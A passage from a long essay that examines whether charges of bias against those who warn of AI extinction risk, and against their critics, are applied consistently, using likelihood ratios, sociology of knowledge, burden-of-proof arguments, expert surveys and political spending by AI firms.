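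new odds = old odds × ratio for the first witness × ratio for the second witness

Suppose a disinterested witness says "high" with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so hearing "high" would raise a listener's probability of H from 50% to 80%. A motivated warner says "high" with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.85 if H is false. That likelihood ratio is only about 1.12, so the same statement would raise the listener's probability from 50% to about 53%.

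Critics are the mirror image. When a disinterested critic says "low", the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. When a motivated critic says it, the ratio is 0.85 divided by 0.95, or about 0.89. If one warner says "high" and one critic says "low", the result depends on whom the listener treats as motivated:

| Whose word the listener discounts | Combined ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50% |
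| Only the warner's | 0.28 | 22% |
| Both, equally | 1 | 50% |
| Only the critic's | 3.58 | 78% |

If both witnesses are equally motivated, a listener who discounts only the warner puts the probability at 22% when it should be 50%. This is the error the inconsistency charge describes. But if only the warner is motivated, the listener is right to say 22%.

A motive weakens testimony without reversing it, so even the motivated warner's "high" is slight evidence for H. It would count against H only if she said "high" more often when H is false than when it is true, and a desire to raise money or please friends does not normally have that effect. The listener's estimate drops to 22% because of the critic, whose undiscounted testimony alone would have lowered it to 20%. So a critic who exposes the warners' motives has removed some evidence for a high estimate, but still needs separate evidence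 for a low one.

The same goes for the listener who discounts both witnesses as unreliable. He returns to 50% because that is where he started, which is not evidence that the truth lies in the middle.

A biased witness can still be very informative when she says something that goes against her bias. In the example, the motivated warner says "low" with probability 0.05 if H is true and 0.15 if it is false, so hearing "low" from her would lower the listener's probability of H from 50% to 25%. Hearing "high" from a motivated critic would raise it from 50% to 75%. Applying this to the head of an AI company who warns of extinction requires knowing whether the warning helps or hurts the company, which is a question about actual motives.

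Testimony also counts for less when the witnesses aren't independent. Ten independent motivated warners who all say "high" would have a combined ratio of about 3, close to that of one disinterested witness. If they have talked one another into the same view, as Karpf alleges, the last nine may add almost nothing. Group loyalty can therefore weaken testimony even when each member is honest and nobody gains financially. The same applies to critics who repeat each other's low estimates.

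Applying the same standard to both sides can justify discounting their claims unequally. Suppose the critic has a smaller stake than the warner, and says "low" with probability 0.85 if H is false and 0.5 if it is true. Her likelihood ratio is then about 0.59. Combined with the motivated warner's 1.12, it brings the listener's probability for H to about 40%. The listener has considered how likely each person was to make their claim if it were false, and has rightly given the critic more weight because the answers differ.

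None of this applies to published arguments that a reader can check, such as Andreessen's about evolved drives. Motive matters there only if the reader has to take something on trust, including that the author has left out nothing important. As Ballantyne notes, a juror knows that a lawyer will call only experts who help the lawyer's side, and may discount their testimony for that reason even if no single expert is biased. Readers can correct for such omissions by reading the critics to find what a warner left out, and vice versa.

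The probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. To justify disbelief, a critic who calls the warners "paid to be doomers" needs the 0.85 to be close to the 0.95, meaning that the warners would have said "high" almost as often if the evidence had pointed the other way. That is a factual claim about what people would say in different circumstances, much like the one in a subjunctive tu quoque, and the fact that the warners are paid does not prove it on its own.

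### When the explanation covers the person who gives it

The listener in the worked example assigns probabilities from outside the dispute, but real listeners have interests and friends too. Suppose a critic says that all beliefs about extinction risk are political. Then the critic's own low estimate must be political as well. And if the critic's reason is that people always follow their interests on contested public questions, the same applies to the critic's explanation of why people fear AI, since that is also a contested public question. If "political" means "not worth believing", the critic has given everyone a reason to reject the critic's own views.

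Much of the sociologist Karl Mannheim's *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) concerns how people expose their opponents' ideas as products of social position. Wolff (2011), in *ideological critique part two*, quotes Mannheim's remark that this tactic gave its first users "a feeling of marvelous superiority", and adds that their opponents soon learned to use it themselves. Journalists did the same in the AI debate when they answered Andreessen's remarks about paid doomers by listing his investments.

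Max Horkheimer, a Marxist philosopher and early critic of Mannheim, describes the stages of Mannheim's theory in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930). In a "particular" accusation of ideology, the accuser says that a certain claim is a deception, conscious or not, that serves the speaker's interest. In a "total" accusation, the accuser challenges the opponent's whole way of thinking, including their concepts. The suggestion that AI firms warn of extinction to attract investors is a particular accusation. Karpf's description of people who give such warnings as sincere ideologues is closer to the total form.

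Mannheim also separates a "special" use of the total accusation, which exempts the accuser, from a "general" use, which includes everyone. He thought Marxists had stopped at the special use, because they traced middle-class thought to class position but treated their own thought as simply true. He made an early and very general form of the inconsistency charge against people who explain their opponents' views socially while regarding their own position as absolute. For them, he wrote, "the decisive step forward has not yet been taken" (reproduced in Econ Analysis Tools, 2018).

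Mannheim argued that every view is partial because people form it from some position in society, but that some views still fit present conditions better than others. He called this position "relationism", and he thought that comparing views gives a wider picture. According to CTWG's *Précis of Mannheim’s Ideology and Utopia*, he also thought that investigators could reach a kind of objectivity by making their own unconscious biases explicit.

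That remedy would improve the AI debate, but only up to a point. If critics and warners declare their funding and friendships, listeners can better judge how far to discount their claims. But like Ballantyne's pilot, the speakers may still be biased in ways they can't see, and disclosure may even make them feel they have dealt with the problem.

Mannheim had trouble applying the general accusation to himself. Horkheimer objected that Mannheim treated history as the gradual unfolding of humanity's essence, a belief that by his own theory should be one more product of a particular time and place. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács mocked the special role Mannheim gave to intellectuals with no firm class attachment, and asked why their thinking should be exempt when everyone else's was not. The same question applies to people in the AI debate who present themselves as detached observers between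 warners and critics.

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, dealt with the problem more directly in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He proposed four principles for the sociology of knowledge, including symmetry and reflexivity. Symmetry requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause, so they may not say that scientists accepted a true theory because of the evidence and a false one because of politics. Reflexivity requires them to apply the same kind of explanation to sociology itself.

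The symmetry principle requires anyone who explains high estimates of p(doom) by donors and social circles to look for the same influences behind low estimates, even if the low estimates are correct. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended a contrary rule, that social explanations are appropriate only for beliefs that cannot be explained by their rational merits. Laudan's rule, which is close to Lewis's, suits a critic who has already refuted the warnings. It is of little use while people still disagree about which estimate is better supported, because each side will say that its own view needs no social explanation.

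Bloor accepts that his principles apply to his own work. Some people object that sociology then refutes itself, but he replies that they wrongly assume a belief with social causes must be false or unjustified. A physicist's belief, or a sociologist's belief about physicists, may depend on training, funding and the respect of colleagues and still be true.

This reply removes the contradiction, and a critic of p(doom) can use it too. The critic can say that beliefs on both sides, including the critic's own, have political causes, and that these causes don't discredit the critic's claim. But then they don't discredit the warners' beliefs either. Bloor can accept this because he wanted to explain scientific beliefs, not debunk them, but a critic who wants people to disregard the warnings needs a further argument.

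Vavova's distinction between local and global doubt suggests which claims about bias can be tested. People can check for a particular distortion only by relying on other beliefs that are not in question. If a critic says that politics determines everything anyone thinks about AI, no such beliefs are left. But others can test a narrower claim, such as that one researcher's income depends on finding the risk high, without first settling how dangerous AI is. For example, they could examine what the researcher said before taking the job, or whether colleagues who reached lower estimates kept their jobs. The critic can accept the same test for his or her own income without contradiction.

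## The critics' reply: the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions

Some critics accept premise 3 of the inconsistency charge. They check high estimates for bias but not low ones, and consider this fair because people with high estimates want to restrict what others may do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this defence in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

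The critics offer several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk of extinction from AI. In a footnote, they grant that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They find those reasons less persuasive, without explaining why, but leave them out mainly because they consider them irrelevant. People who warn of extinction use high estimates to argue for policies that restrict freedom, and the critics conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". They add that if people ever used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

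### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

- **B1.** A government may limit people's freedom only for reasons it can justify to them, and not because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
- **B2.** Some warners want governments to limit freedom, for example by restricting AI development or the release of models that anyone can download and modify. They support this with high estimates of p(doom).
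- **B3.** Nobody can justify those estimates to a reasonable sceptic.
- **B4.** Governments therefore may not restrict AI on the strength of those estimates.
- **B5.** Nobody uses low estimates to argue for restrictions.
- **B6.** Only high estimates therefore need checking for bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of their essay on B3. There are no past cases to count, so people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these provide no evidence about the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

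Forecasters can sometimes calculate a risk from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No similar theory covers technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement. A sceptic might trust it if the forecaster had a good record, but skill in one field may not carry over to another. For example, if someone who was very good at predicting elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them.

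B3 is convincing for exact figures but less so for rough ones, because a sceptic who rejects Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% might still agree that the risk is greater than one in a million. The step from B5 to B6 is more doubtful, because it moves from a claim about who has to justify a policy to a claim about which errors are worth looking for.

### Reasons why estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI researchers are self-selected. Many enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. They add that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community, which resembles Karpf's explanation by social reward. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement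 that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members have long worried about extinction. Extinction forecasters have no past outcomes that could reveal a bias, whereas election forecasters who always favoured the incumbent would discover their error after a few elections.

Selection can also bias estimates downward. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so surveys of AI researchers may miss some of the most worried people. A list of upward biases can't show which effect is larger. If some biases double people's estimates and others halve them, an estimate of 10% needs no correction, but a reader who has heard only about the upward biases will cut it to 5%.

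Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way forecasting contests score answers. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% loses 4.6 points, one who gave it 0.1% loses 6.9, and the penalty for giving it zero is infinite. When the event doesn't happen, the penalties are only 0.01, 0.001 and zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who are unsure should report a probability near the top of their range.

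This distorts less than it seems to. They explain in another footnote that the best strategy under such a score is to report the mean of the range, whereas a person's "true belief" may be closer to the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the right figure is 10% and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.1%. Her median is 0.1% and her mean is about 2.6%. But 2.6% is also her overall probability that the event will happen, and the number she should use when deciding what to do about it, so she isn't exaggerating when she reports it.

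### Whether a track record would expose the error

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record would not reveal a forecaster's habit of overestimating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Both always know the true probability. The first always reports it, and the second reports 1% whenever it is lower than that, even if the true risk is one in a million.

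To be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

The numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree only slightly, and on only one question in a hundred. On those questions the perfect forecaster's log score is better by about 0.0025 on average, or 0.000025 per forecast across all questions. Luck typically shifts a single score by about 0.32. Averaging over N forecasts reduces this to 0.32/√N, which falls to 0.000025 only when N reaches about 160 million. The Brier score needs more forecasts because squaring makes small differences even smaller.

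They claim that scoring is "extremely sensitive" to underestimates, and give the example of a forecaster who says zero. But the same calculation gives a different result for forecasters who underestimate small risks without ever saying zero. The table shows how many forecasts it takes for the average gap in scores to equal the typical effect of luck. Being 95% sure would take nearly three times as many forecasts in each case.

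| What the forecaster does with risks below 1% | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports them all as 1% | 160 million | 0.9 trillion |
| Divides them by ten | 20 million | 1.4 trillion |
| Reports them all as one in a million | 0.7 million | 0.9 trillion |
| Multiplies them by ten | 0.8 million | 0.14 billion |

Under the log score, dividing small risks by ten is about eight times easier to detect than never forecasting below 1%, but under the Brier score it is slightly harder. Under both scores, it is much harder to detect than multiplying the risks by ten. Even a forecaster who puts all these risks at zero goes undetected until one of the events happens, which takes about 20,000 forecasts on average.

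The figures also assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. Exposing the forecaster who never goes below 1% would then take about 40,000 forecasts on the log score, or 30,000 on the Brier score. Exposing the one who divides by ten would take about 50,000 on the log score, or 110,000 on the Brier score.

Few people will ever make that many forecasts, so a good record can't show that someone's p(doom) is right. The example therefore supports B3. But a record is about as bad a way to detect mistaken low estimates as mistaken high ones, so the example gives us no reason to be more suspicious of high estimates.

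### Whether an unknown risk is a low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that fit many different estimates of the risk and would do more good than harm even if it were negligible. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

Hardly any insurance would pass the critics' test, which judges AI policies as if the risk were near zero. Fire insurance is a waste of money for a homeowner whose risk of fire is negligible. People buy it because they know their risk isn't negligible, or don't know whether it is. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, there is no obvious reason to test policies against a risk near zero and not also against a risk of 20%.

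Other readers objected that the two academics treat an unknowable risk as a low one. The academics never give a p(doom) of their own, but some of their remarks suggest that it is low. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%. They also warn that even the low estimates of forecasting experts may be "vast overestimates". But if the risk can't be reliably estimated, as they argue, those estimates could just as well be vast underestimates.

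They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. Englander asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. They could answer that we often know whether an action raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can know that a seat belt makes her safer without knowing her chance of a crash. But they would still need an argument about how restrictions would work, and people who warn of extinction can likewise argue that a slowdown would reduce the risk without first proving that the risk is 10%.

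Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what people assume about human action when they give a p(doom). Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth and are sure that a space mission will divert it. The probability of a collision is close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, someone might give a low p(doom) because she expects governments to restrict AI in time. Her estimate is not an argument against restrictions, and a critic who quotes it should first find out what she assumed.

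Andreessen's complaint that the warnings are untestable has a similar weakness. Suppose one person expects AI systems to become far more capable than human beings and then kill everyone, while another expects the same progress and no catastrophe. Each new advance fits both views, and neither person can point to a test that would distinguish them in advance, so the lack of a test counts equally against both. It counts more against anyone who claims to be nearly certain, whether 99% certain of catastrophe or 99.99% certain that nothing will happen, because a theory good enough to support such confidence should also yield some surprising predictions that we can check earlier.

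### Owing reasons for a policy and weighing evidence

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof, so the jury should acquit if the evidence is weak. But acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant is probably innocent. A juror who privately estimates how likely he is to be guilty should consider everything she knows, including errors that might have favoured him.

Critics can use the burden of proof in the same way to oppose a restriction. They can tell the warners, "You haven't shown that the risk is high enough", without giving an estimate of their own. It would then be unfair to demand that they defend a low estimate. This answers the inconsistency charge, but only for critics who don't also claim that the risk is low.

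A critic who also claims that the risk is low has to support that claim. Who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect how likely a motivated person is to call the risk "high" or "low" against the evidence. If the critic and the warner are equally motivated, a listener can't justify discounting only the warner's word on the grounds that the warner wanted a new law.

Some people who warn of extinction respect the distinction too. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court. Judges exclude some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, such as rumours about where the defendant was. Scientists also have strict norms about what counts as evidence, which help people with different starting assumptions agree. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but was more sympathetic to their essay than most people who are as worried as she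 is.

Cotra also describes a drawback of such norms. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The norms gave an individual in 1920 no reason to believe that Arrhenius was wrong. With an extinction risk, the time to act could run out before scientists agree.

### How the cost of error changes the evidence needed

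Criminal courts demand strong proof partly because punishing an innocent person is a serious mistake. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

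Applied to AI, this means comparing the cost of an unnecessary restriction with the cost of a catastrophe that a restriction could have prevented. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a loss of 100 units. If the probability of the loss without the restriction is p, the expected benefit is half of p times 100, or 50p. The restriction pays for itself when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2%. In general, it pays when

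p > C ÷ (r × L)

where C is the cost of the restriction, r is the fraction of the risk that it removes, and L is the size of the loss.

On these numbers, a government should favour the restriction even if it is 97% sure that nothing will happen. The forecaster whose range had a mean of 2.6% and a median of 0.1% should favour it too, although she thinks the lower figure is three times as likely to be right. Demanding strong evidence of danger before acting would be a mistake here, because failing to prevent a real catastrophe would do so much more harm than imposing an unnecessary restriction.

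The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the restriction removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%. If it halves the risk but costs 10 units, the threshold is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor quote median estimates of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for forecasting experts from a forecasting tournament, and these fall on opposite sides of the original 2% threshold.

The most important number may be r, the fraction by which a restriction reduces the risk of extinction, and many arguments about p(doom) would be more useful if they were about r instead. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, r is negative, no value of p makes a restriction worthwhile, and a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against it. A government might also be unsure of r. If it sees a 60% chance that a restriction would halve the risk and a 40% chance that it would raise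 the risk by half, the average reduction is only a tenth, and the threshold for p is again 10%.

Heather Douglas, who has developed the idea of inductive risk since 2000, holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. This supports the separation between policy and belief. A critic who values freedom highly can see restrictions as a serious harm and so demand a higher p before accepting them, but neither valuing freedom nor fearing extinction changes p itself.

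### The critics' answer from public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation when people use it with huge losses and invented probabilities. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, L is so large that any value of p justifies any restriction. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk to billions of them seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to take such measures on the basis of guesses.

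The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons from large stakes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he is not sure how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since the world has just over eight billion people. But the 0.1% is an assumption, and a reduction a thousand times smaller would be just as hard to rule out.

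The institute also restricts nobody's freedom. Gowers can act on a guess because he and his colleagues are using their own time. The burden of proof in B1 applies only when a government forces people to make sacrifices, so nobody has to meet it before doing research or taking voluntary precautions.

Critics can say that a favourable calculation is not enough to justify a government's use of force. Political philosophers call the principle behind B1 public justification, and often associate it with John Rawls. On this view, a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, even if the limit would do good on balance. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions burden some people more than others. They ask how a government could persuade a company that relies on freely available models to give them up because of someone else's guess.

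Under this principle, a threshold of 2% might not settle the matter, because reasonable people disagree about whether p is above 2% and about the values of r and L. If a state may act only on what none of them can reasonably reject, it must not act on any of these numbers, and people stay free to build AI.

Warners can object that a dangerous experiment also burdens the people living near it. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, the rest of the world hasn't agreed to the risk, and many reasonable people would reject the company's belief that the risk is negligible. B1 protects the company from the state but gives everyone else no protection from the company. Critics can answer that the state has special duties because it uses force, but they then need to explain why a government that permits a danger owes no justification to the people endangered.

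The law places the burden of proof on different sides in different situations. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Critics who appeal to a default of freedom therefore have to show that building advanced AI is more like the ordinary activities people may do without permission than like selling a new medicine. That depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so the question of who bears the burden of proof can't be settled entirely before looking at the evidence.

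### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in November 2026

The two academics have since said more about what they would do instead of restricting AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species, and they reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of superintelligence.

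Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new non-profit research organisation and take a position that differs in emphasis from the 2024 essay. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, than on restricting access to models. They treat making the models safe as only one part of the defence.

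Kapoor and colleagues also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They are discussing limits on AI adoption, and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, so they are not endorsing a halt to development. But they do accept that delay can have benefits, which a government would have to weigh against the drawbacks.

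Some researchers plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Results like these could change the views of both those who warn of extinction and their critics, because many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI being able to do such research.

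Greater resilience would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 test. Englander's question still applies, though. Stronger hospitals and better computer security would help against many accidents and attacks, but if the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system were 10%, a government would also need to know how much of that risk these measures would remove.

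## Whether the interests on the two sides are alike

Premise 2 of the inconsistency charge is that critics have their own motives for preferring a low estimate. A weak version of this premise is easy to prove, because almost everybody in the dispute has some motive. But critics could still be right to discount the warners more heavily if the warners' interests are larger or distort judgement more.

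We can ask the same five questions about anyone on either side. Does the person's money depend on the estimate? Does their career depend on it? Does the estimate suit an ideology they already held? Would their friends and colleagues punish them for changing their mind? What did they say about the risk before they had any of these stakes? The last question is the most useful, because those stakes can't have caused a belief the person already held.

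The labels "warner" and "critic" are too broad for this audit. A company founder and a university lecturer may agree about the risk but have little else in common, so the table separates four groups. The table covers only the first four questions, because earlier statements differ from person to person.

| | Warners | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Shares in AI companies; a reputation for caution; old ties to the AI safety community | Shares in AI companies or funds; faith in technology; ties to other investors |
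| Employees | Pay and shares that a slowdown could reduce; worried colleagues | Pay and shares that a slowdown could reduce; unworried colleagues |
| Funded advocates | Donors who fear AI | Donors who oppose AI rules |
| Academics outside the companies | Grants, attention and the importance of their field | Grants, attention and, for some, a rival cause such as AI's present harms |

The direction of a financial interest matters as much as its size. An Anthropic employee owns shares that would probably lose value if governments halted AI development. That gives the employee a financial reason to hope that the extinction risk is low, even if their colleagues put it at 10%.

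### Academics and the 2024 survey

Alexander argues against the claim that AI companies invented the warnings for profit. He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander is not neutral, since he is a well-known Rationalist blogger and co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites.

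His evidence about outside experts comes mainly from the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers announced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. More than half put the risk at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But someone could want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misuse, without having a high p(doom).

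The share of researchers at 10% or above also depends on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round it ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question, so "more than half" does not hold for every version.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspect that this influenced how it framed its survey's questions about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that much of the money goes to respondents, to get more of them to answer and so make the sample less biased. She thinks it would be odd to pay for that and then bias the results to please a donor. This answers an accusation of deliberate cheating, but a donor's outlook can also unintentionally influence which questions people think of asking.

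Her data are more persuasive. In 2023 the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The main remaining weakness is that only 15% of the people she contacted took part.

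The result for people who had hardly thought about the subject is some evidence against Karpf's explanation as well as the corporate plot. Someone who can barely remember discussing superintelligence has not spent years among Rationalists. But when such a person answers 5%, they may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a different pattern, in which the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Warners can say that people become worried once they understand the arguments, while critics can say that people who are already worried read more about the subject, or that reading about it draws people into a community that rewards worry. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they encountered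 the arguments, and preferably choose at random who encountered them.

Alexander says that outsiders are "just as concerned", but the figures don't show this. Grace found only that industry and academic respondents both gave medians of at least 5% in 2023. Academics also have interests of their own. An AI researcher who says that the field could end the world is also saying that it is important, and many academics hope for a grant or a job from AI companies.

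The same survey shows that many sceptics have no company to protect. Nearly half of the researchers gave less than 10%, and most of those were presumably academics too. They aren't critics in the full sense, since they can disagree with warners without having a theory about their motives. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to being critics in that sense. Both made their names at Princeton, and neither runs an AI company, though their book *AI Snake Oil* and their new research organisation give them reputations to defend. A worried professor with a book about extinction has much the same kind of interest.

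Left-wing critics such as Lennard and Bode don't have an obvious financial reason to prefer a low estimate either. Their likely bias comes from caring about a cause that competes with extinction risk for attention. Readers who believed that extinction was close would worry less about data centres. Campaigners against extinction have a similar interest, since they lose readers when newspapers cover data centres instead.

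### Employees and people who gave up equity

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The statement is modest evidence of what employees believe, because its signers ask for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and they give no probability of extinction. Signing alongside more than a thousand colleagues is also fairly safe. Some employees have gone further under their own names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

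People who left have given stronger evidence, because they gave something up to leave. Alexander lists several. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Hinton, whom Alexander also cites as an expert with no tie to a major AI company, had one until he resigned from Google in 2023 to warn the public.

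These people gave high estimates of the risk when they stood to gain financially from low ones, so a listener should give their word more weight than that of someone paid to worry. But they may have gained in other ways. Coxon's posts attracted more than 24 million views, and a person who values the respect of worried friends more than shares might happily give up the shares for it. The list is also selective. An employee who leaves because AI seems dangerous has a reason to announce it, whereas one who finds the work dull and thinks the danger is exaggerated will probably leave without saying anything publicly.

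In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", and said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language for the press. If the warnings were marketing, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. This is one man's account, and he had strong views of his own, but others could check it, for example if a lawsuit made the companies' internal messages public.

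Among the critics, the researcher Timnit Gebru is a partial parallel to Coxon. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google has said that she resigned. Gebru later became one of the sharpest critics of talk about AI extinction, and it would be unreasonable to accuse her of dismissing the risk to please the industry. However, her dispute with Google was over her work on AI's present harms, not over a low p(doom). A closer parallel would be a safety researcher who gave up a salary after deciding that the risk was small.

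### What company leaders said before they had companies

Amodei's part in the 2013 debate is Alexander's best evidence that a leader's belief came before the money. Alexander also cites a 2017 episode reported in *The New Yorker*. Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

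A private presentation to executives doesn't impress customers, so this episode also counts against the marketing explanation. Two senior people at the same company wanted opposite things, so talking about "the AI companies" as a group explains little.

An early statement can show how a belief began, but not why the person still holds it, because a motive that had nothing to do with forming a belief can still protect it from new evidence. Anthropic has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously. If Amodei now concluded that the danger was small, he would embarrass his company and disappoint many of the people who work for it.

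The belief may also have led to the financial interest. People who fear AI are more likely to found a company that promises to build it safely, and people who think it harmless are more likely to invest in companies that make no such promise. In both cases, financial interest and belief would be correlated even if the interest had no influence on the belief.

This test gives mixed results for the leading critics. Barnett says that he argued publicly against AI risk from at least 2023, and had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he co-founded Mechanize. If so, profit didn't create his view. LeCun was already dismissing the danger in 2023, before he founded his present company, but he was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Andreessen was already investing in AI when he wrote his essay. The test can't rule out that financial interest led LeCun and Andreessen to their views, but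 it doesn't show that it did, because both may have thought AI safe before they had anything to gain from it.

### Whether a plot would make sense, and where the political money goes

Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be stupid, because a company that says its product might kill everyone invites new laws, public anger and resignations. The anger, at least, is real. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen says the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

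Investors seem less troubled. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A warning could harm the industry but help the firm that gives it, if customers and officials come to trust that firm more than its rivals. Companies also adopt bad strategies fairly often. So the argument makes a plot less likely, but it is weaker evidence than what Amodei said in 2013.

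Political spending is a better guide to what companies want from governments than their leaders' speeches. According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

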